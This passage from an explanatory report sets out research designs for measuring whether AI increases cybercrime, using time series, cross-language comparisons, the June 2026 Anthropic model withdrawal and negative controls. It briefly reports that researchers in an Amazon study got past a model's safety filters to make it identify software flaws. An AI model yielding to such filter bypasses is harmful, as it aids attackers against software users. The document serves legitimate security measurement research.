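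How long a rise lasts helps separate AI from shocks like these. The booter market recovered and the volunteers lost interest, but attackers who have learned to use AI will probably keep using it, so a rise that disappears within six weeks is more likely to have another cause. AI could explain a lasting rise, but so could other lasting changes, such as a new reporting rule.

### ChatGPT's release as the break

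Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, applied this equation to November 30, 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. They used reports from two public sites, AbuseIPDB for internet addresses involved in malicious activity and Chainabuse for cryptocurrency scams.

| Weekly reports | AbuseIPDB | Chainabuse |
|---|---|---|
| Level at the start (*b0*) | 3,931,000 | 529 |
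| Weekly growth before ChatGPT (*b1*) | 14,110 | 4.2 |
| Jump at release (*b2*) | 1,120,000 | 722 |
| Change in weekly growth (*b3*) | −16,670 (not significant) | +10.2 |

On these figures, AbuseIPDB reports rose abruptly to about 24 percent above the level the old trend had reached, and scam reports to about 76 percent above it. Luu and Samuel conclude that ChatGPT's release is associated with an increase in cybercrime, but they urge caution about causation.

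An immediate jump this large is hard to attribute to ChatGPT, because criminals would have had to try the chatbot, find a use for it and carry out far more attacks very quickly. But what the model fits as a jump may actually have been a rapid rise over a few months, so the timing alone doesn't rule AI out. Companies can also connect their security systems to AbuseIPDB, so a few large new contributors could produce the same jump without any increase in attacks. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in the same month could also explain the jump in scam reports.

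The change in the growth of scam reports after the release is also uncertain. When Luu and Samuel adjusted for correlation between neighboring weeks and for the price of bitcoin, the jump in reports remained significant, but the change in growth did not.

A different indicator could have reversed the result. Police seized the 49 booter domains two weeks after ChatGPT's release, so applying the same equation to denial-of-service attacks might have made ChatGPT appear to reduce cybercrime.

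A simple check is to rerun the model with false release dates. If an analyst tries every week from 2021 to 2023 and finds equally large jumps at a fifth of them, the jump at ChatGPT's release is weak evidence of an AI effect. A better remedy is a comparison series, which Luu and Samuel mention as an improvement but did not use.

### Comparing languages

Difference-in-differences compares the change in a group exposed to AI with the change in a less exposed group. For example, a study could compare phishing in German with phishing in English. OECD's *AI-Driven Internet Fraud Surges in Germany, Exploiting Language Barriers* (2026), a summary on an incident monitor, reports that German federal police see more and better online fraud as AI helps criminals overcome the language barrier. That barrier never gave English speakers much protection, so phishing in English should have gained less from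 AI translation.

Suppose phishing reports in a language that few criminals speak rise from 100 to 180 a month, while reports in English rise from 1,000 to 1,200. Reports in the first language grew by a factor of 1.8 and those in English by a factor of 1.2, so the relative excess is

*1.8 ÷ 1.2 = 1.5*

If the first language had grown at the English rate, it would have had 120 reports. The other 60 are the estimated effect. If the reports are independent, the 95 percent interval for the ratio is roughly 1.2 to 1.9, counting only chance variation. Phishing comes in campaigns, so the reports are not independent and the true interval is wider.

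The result depends on whether the analyst compares ratios or differences. Subtracting instead of dividing would give a rise of 80 in the protected language and 200 in English, so AI would seem to have helped English phishing more. Ratios make more sense when the groups differ greatly in size, but the analyst should choose the measure before seeing the result.

The method relies on the parallel-trends assumption, which here means that without AI, reports in both languages would have grown by the same proportion. It could fail in several ways:

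- Banks in the smaller country may have moved more of their customers online, which gives phishers more to steal.
- The country may have opened a new reporting website, so that victims report a larger share of the messages they receive.
- Ordinary translation software may have improved most for the smaller language.
- Gangs may have moved from English-speaking victims to the newly accessible ones. This displacement lowers the English count and so exaggerates the effect.

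Phishers who write in English also use AI, which has the opposite effect. If English reports would have risen only to 1,100 without AI, the ratio should have been 1.8 ÷ 1.1, or about 1.64. The comparison measures how much more AI helped in one language than in the other, so it misses any uplift common to both.

Several years of data from before ChatGPT would show whether trends in the two languages used to move together. Researchers could also compare several small languages, since a local change such as a new reporting website in Finland can't explain a rise in Hungarian.

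British police provided a real example by buying Google adverts, shown only in the UK from late December 2017 to June 2018, warning that denial-of-service attacks are illegal. Collier and colleagues report that the slope of the UK trend in attacks fell from 3.2 in 2017 to −0.1 during the campaign, while the US slope rose from 5.3 to 6.8. The trends weren't parallel beforehand, because US attacks were already growing faster. But if the UK slope had risen by the same amount as the US slope, it would have reached 4.7, and if it had risen by the same proportion, 4.1. Both figures are far above −0.1, so the conclusion is the same with either correction.

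### Model releases as natural experiments

A natural experiment is an event outside the researchers' control that changes some people's circumstances almost as an experiment would. The adverts worked well as one because they started on a known date and in one country, but AI model releases have neither advantage.

Attackers adopt a model gradually, so an analyst looking for a jump in the first month after its release may find almost nothing. By the time adoption speeds up, another developer will probably have released a new model.

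The date of exposure is also unclear for attackers who use open models or resold access, like those described in the NCSC statement that Martin reports. Some may have used capable models for months before a given release, and others may get the new model only when resellers offer it.

Frequent model releases make it easy to match a change to a release by coincidence. If developers release one important model a month at even intervals, every date in the year is within about 15 days of a release. Hughes and colleagues plotted criminal forum topics against release dates. Talk about AI and jobs rose sharply around the releases of Claude 4 and GPT-5, while talk about image generation stayed fairly steady through several new models. Someone who picked the model after seeing a rise could nearly always find one released at about the right time.

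The release date of a ready-made attack framework may be more useful to a study than that of a model, because attackers have to obtain the framework before using it and defenders can learn to recognize it. Researchers would still have to account for how easily current frameworks can be detected.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

Suddenly removing a model avoids the problem of slow adoption because everyone loses access at once. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, according to a notice quoted by Willison (2026), and withdrew them from June 12 to July 1. The US government had barred only foreign nationals from using the models, but Anthropic cut off all users because it could not reliably check nationality in real time.

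That decision removed the best comparison. If Anthropic had been able to block only foreign users, researchers could have compared them with Americans who kept access. Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 allowed such a comparison. *Impact of the Availability of ChatGPT on Software Development* (2024) describes a study that compared Italian programmers with French and Austrian ones and found that the Italians became less likely to release new software on a given day. So even a short ban can have a measurable effect if researchers can see each person's output and a similar group keeps access.

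Three studies of the June withdrawal would still be worth trying:

- Anthropic could check whether people who had sent malicious requests to Fable 5 moved to its older models, and whether they achieved less there.
- Operators of decoy systems could check whether AI-driven attacks fell after June 12 and rose after July 1.
- Researchers could examine defenders. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban covered cyber defenders at international partners. On June 26 the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again, so for a few days American defenders had it and foreign ones didn't. A study could compare how many flaws each group reported, though a few days is very little time.

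A study of attacks would probably find no effect, whether or not AI gives attackers a large uplift. Fable 5 had been public for only three days when it was withdrawn, so few attackers could have come to depend on it. It also had filters against security-related requests, and attackers had alternatives. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* reports that the withdrawal order followed an Amazon study in which researchers got past the filters and had the model identify software flaws. In Anthropic's tests, several weaker models, including GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and the company's older Claude Opus 4.8, also found these flaws. A study of the withdrawal could therefore measure only what Fable 5 added to those models, which is much less than what AI as a whole gives attackers.

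The withdrawal may also have prevented too few attacks to detect. Suppose defenders normally record 1,000 attacks in 19 days, 2 percent of them depend on Fable 5, and attackers carry out half of those with another model instead. The withdrawal would then prevent 10 attacks, but chance alone typically moves a count of 1,000 by about 32. Researchers would need records of about 157,000 independent attacks in each of two equal periods to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 1 percent fall between them.

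The periods before and after the gap also aren't comparable. June 9 was also the second Tuesday of the month, when Microsoft publishes its patches, and the June batch was its largest up to then. Attackers had many new patches to study just as Fable 5 was released and then became unavailable. When the model returned, it had a new filter that blocked the technique from the Amazon study more than 99 percent of the time.

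### Attacks that AI should not affect

A negative control is an outcome that the suspected cause should not change but that most rival causes would. If it changes, another cause is affecting it. Suppose a privacy regulator's count of hacking reports rises from 300 to 900 a month, and its count of lost laptops and misdirected letters rises from 200 to 300. AI doesn't make people lose laptops, so the second rise probably reflects a greater willingness to report. Dividing the growth in hacking reports by the growth in the other reports (3 ÷ 1.5) leaves a doubling to explain.

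The control has to pass through the same recording process as the main outcome. Lost laptops would not work as a control if a new law required companies to report only hacking. The control must also be unaffected by AI. Attacks rented from booters are a reasonable candidate because the customer only has to choose a target and pay, although AI might help someone build a better booter. In the study by Collier and colleagues, attacks on China behaved much like a negative control, showing no effect from police actions directed mainly at Western booters.

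A dose-response test checks whether more exposure to AI goes with a larger change. Researchers could use laboratory tests to rank 20 languages by how much recent models improved at writing them, and then see whether phishing grew most in the languages at the top. Few other causes would produce the same order across 20 languages. Researchers would have to fix the ranking before looking at the phishing data, so that they couldn't adjust it to fit.

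When a provider bans a group's accounts, researchers could compare the group's attacks before and after the ban with those of similar groups that hadn't yet lost access. This would be a fairer test than ranking criminals by how much AI they use, because the most successful ones can also afford the most AI. It would tend to underestimate uplift, though, because a group that quickly moved to an open model would show little change.

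### When several indicators agree

Agreement among indicators is useful only if their errors are independent. Suppose each of three indicators has a 20 percent chance of showing a rise that didn't happen. All three will show a false rise less than 1 percent of the time if their errors are independent, but may do so almost 20 percent of the time if they all draw on the same press reports.

The evidence on the FBI's December 2018 operation against booters meets this standard. The decoy machines recorded fewer attacks, and so did the counters that booters display on their own websites. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp and colleagues, 2019), by a second team, found a temporary reduction in traffic data from one internet exchange and two internet providers. Neither a fault in the decoys nor a booter lying about its sales could explain the drop in all three sources. Collier and colleagues suggest that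 the traffic study found a smaller drop because it covered only a few months and so couldn't adjust for seasonal changes.

The indicators of AI uplift are less independent than they appear. For example, VulnCheck supplies most of the Zero Day Clock's exploitation dates, so agreement between the two would be little extra evidence.

The table sets out the most useful check for each indicator.

| Indicator | Expected change under uplift | Strongest rival cause | Best check |
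|---|---|---|---|
| Median time to exploit | Falls | Right-censoring of recent data | Follow every vulnerability for the same length of time |
| Vulnerabilities exploited within 31 days | Rises | More disclosures by defenders who use AI | Compare flaws of similar severity in similar products |
| Disclosed vulnerabilities | No clear prediction | Defenders' use of AI | Use only to adjust other indicators |
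| Phishing reports | Rises | The opening or closure of a large phishing service | Compare languages, and count campaigns |
| Telephone fraud | Rises | Displacement from email | Add email and telephone cases together |
| Breach reports | Rises | New reporting duties and duplicate reports | Merge reports of the same attack, and compare with lost devices |
| Money lost | Rises | A few very large losses | Count victims separately |
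| Price of access to a company | Either direction | The supply of stolen passwords | Track sales of similar goods as well as prices |
| Share of attacks labeled as AI-assisted | Rises, even without uplift | Better detection and more publicity | Have investigators judge old and new cases without dates |

The last check would calibrate investigators in the same way as phishing detectors. They would receive a mix of recent intrusions and intrusions from before ChatGPT, with the dates removed. Any old case in which they saw signs of a language model would be a false positive, and the share of old cases they misjudged this way would show how far to trust their judgments about the new ones.

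### Who holds the data

Most of these designs need existing records that outside researchers can't see. The records would have to include the date of each break-in (not just the date of the report), the number of systems or people under observation, and any evidence of AI use. UK AISI's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* notes that reports of AI-enabled fraud don't always name the model or describe how well existing defenses performed.

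| Data | Main holders | What it would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of malicious accounts, with ban dates | AI developers | Tests of whether attacks fall after a ban |
| Evidence from intrusions | Victims and the firms that investigate for them | Blind judgments of AI use, and dates of entry |
| Email archives from before ChatGPT | Email and security companies | Comparisons between languages |
| Insurance claims and refunded fraud | Insurers and banks | Estimates of losses that don't depend on police reports |
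| Forum posts and booter attacks | Cambridge Cybercrime Centre | Negative controls and long trends |

The Cambridge center shows that data sharing can work. It supplied data for the booter studies and the forum research by Hughes and colleagues. Other academics can obtain the forum collection under an agreement and check the results, though the center doesn't release the full collection to the public.

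The most developed proposal, from *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, is a public Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange. It would work like the existing Global Signal Exchange, a clearing house for signs of online scams. The essay also proposes that governments collect evidence from incidents themselves, and that public funders pay for better forensics and for decoys designed to attract AI agents.

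Cost is probably the easiest objection to answer. A decoy network costs little to run compared with the losses it helps to measure. Keeping it unchanged for many years is harder, since sponsors may prefer something new. Investigating intrusions more thoroughly costs much more, because many victims want their systems restored quickly and have no reason to pay to find out whether the intruder used AI.

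Secrecy is a more serious obstacle. Victims worry about lawsuits and lost customers, and security companies sell the intelligence that researchers want for free. AI developers may not want to publish evidence that criminals benefit from their products. Attackers could also learn what to hide if an exchange revealed how investigators recognize AI agents. Delaying publication and leaving out detection methods would reduce that risk.

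Privacy matters most for AI developers' logs, which contain conversations with many innocent people, including professional security testers. To protect them, every developer could run the same agreed analysis on its own logs and release only the totals, such as the number of malicious accounts each week by language. Developers would have to withhold very small totals, which could still identify a victim. An independent auditor would also need access to a sample of the logs to check that each developer had counted honestly.
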